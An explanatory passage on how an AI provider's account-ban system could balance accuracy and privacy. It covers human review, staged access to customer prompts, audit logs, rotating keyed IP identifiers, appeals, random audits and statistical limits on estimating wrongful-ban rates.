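Anthropic combines automated systems with human review to enforce its rules. Suppose reviewers examine the same 10,800 accounts, reject 90% of the false links and mistakenly reject 5% of the correct ones. They would then ban 760 offenders' accounts and 1,000 innocent ones. Precision would rise from 7% to 43%, but most of the bans would still be wrong. At 20 minutes per account, the review would take 3,600 hours, or about two people working full-time for a year.

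Reviewers would also have read the records of 10,000 innocent customers. Staged access can reduce that intrusion. If reviewers first clear 8,000 of those customers using payment and network records, they need to read prompts from only the other 2,000. Anthropic already bars its staff by default from reading the conversations it retains from its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can read them only in certain cases, such as after an automated flag.

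Each time one of these reviewers opens a conversation, Anthropic records it in a log that the reviewer can't alter. The log can deter staff from snooping and help detect it, but it can't be used to check whether a link was correct unless it also records the evidence behind the decision. That evidence matters in an appeal because the provider may have kept flagged prompts for two years but deleted ordinary ones after 30 days, including some that could have shown an innocent purpose.

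Short-lived identifiers limit how far back anyone can search. A provider could replace each IP address with a code that depends on a secret key, then change the key every 30 days and destroy the old one. Within a period, the same address always produces the same code, so analysts can match accounts without seeing the address. Across periods, the codes no longer match. For two visits d days apart, where d is less than 30 and the first visit falls at a random point in the period:

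chance that the codes match = 1 − d ÷ 30

An operator who returned from the same address after ten days would match about 67% of the time, and one who returned after 30 days or more would never match. The provider could keep the addresses of banned accounts for longer. The codes are still personal data as long as the provider holds the key.

Appeals correct some mistakes but give a poor estimate of how many there are. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 wrongly banned customers appeal and 160 of them succeed. The provider has then reversed 9% of its 1,760 bans, although 57% were wrong. Customers may not appeal because they don't know why they lost access, can't share the relevant text or find it easier to open an account elsewhere.

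A better method is to choose bans at random and have a separate team investigate them from the beginning. With a sample of 200 bans, the estimated rate of wrongful bans would usually fall within about seven percentage points of the true rate, if the team could recognise the errors. The two teams could still make the same mistake if they relied on the same incomplete data.

Providers could also publish the results. The Digital Services Act already requires many online services to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. These figures can mislead if the provider counts the wrong thing. Khilar ran one test on 960 samples of accounts without a false alarm, but concluded that the true error rate could be as high as about 12%, because the samples came from only 24 weeks and samples from the same week resemble each other. Treating all 960 samples as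 independent would have suggested a rate below about 0.3%.

If n independent tests turn up no errors, then by a common rule of thumb the true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. Bans in the same cluster may not be independent tests, because one busy VPN address can produce hundreds of false links at once. If a provider checks 1,000 banned accounts from 20 clusters and finds no mistakes, the number of independent tests may be closer to 20 than to 1,000, and as many as 15% of the clusters could still be wrong.
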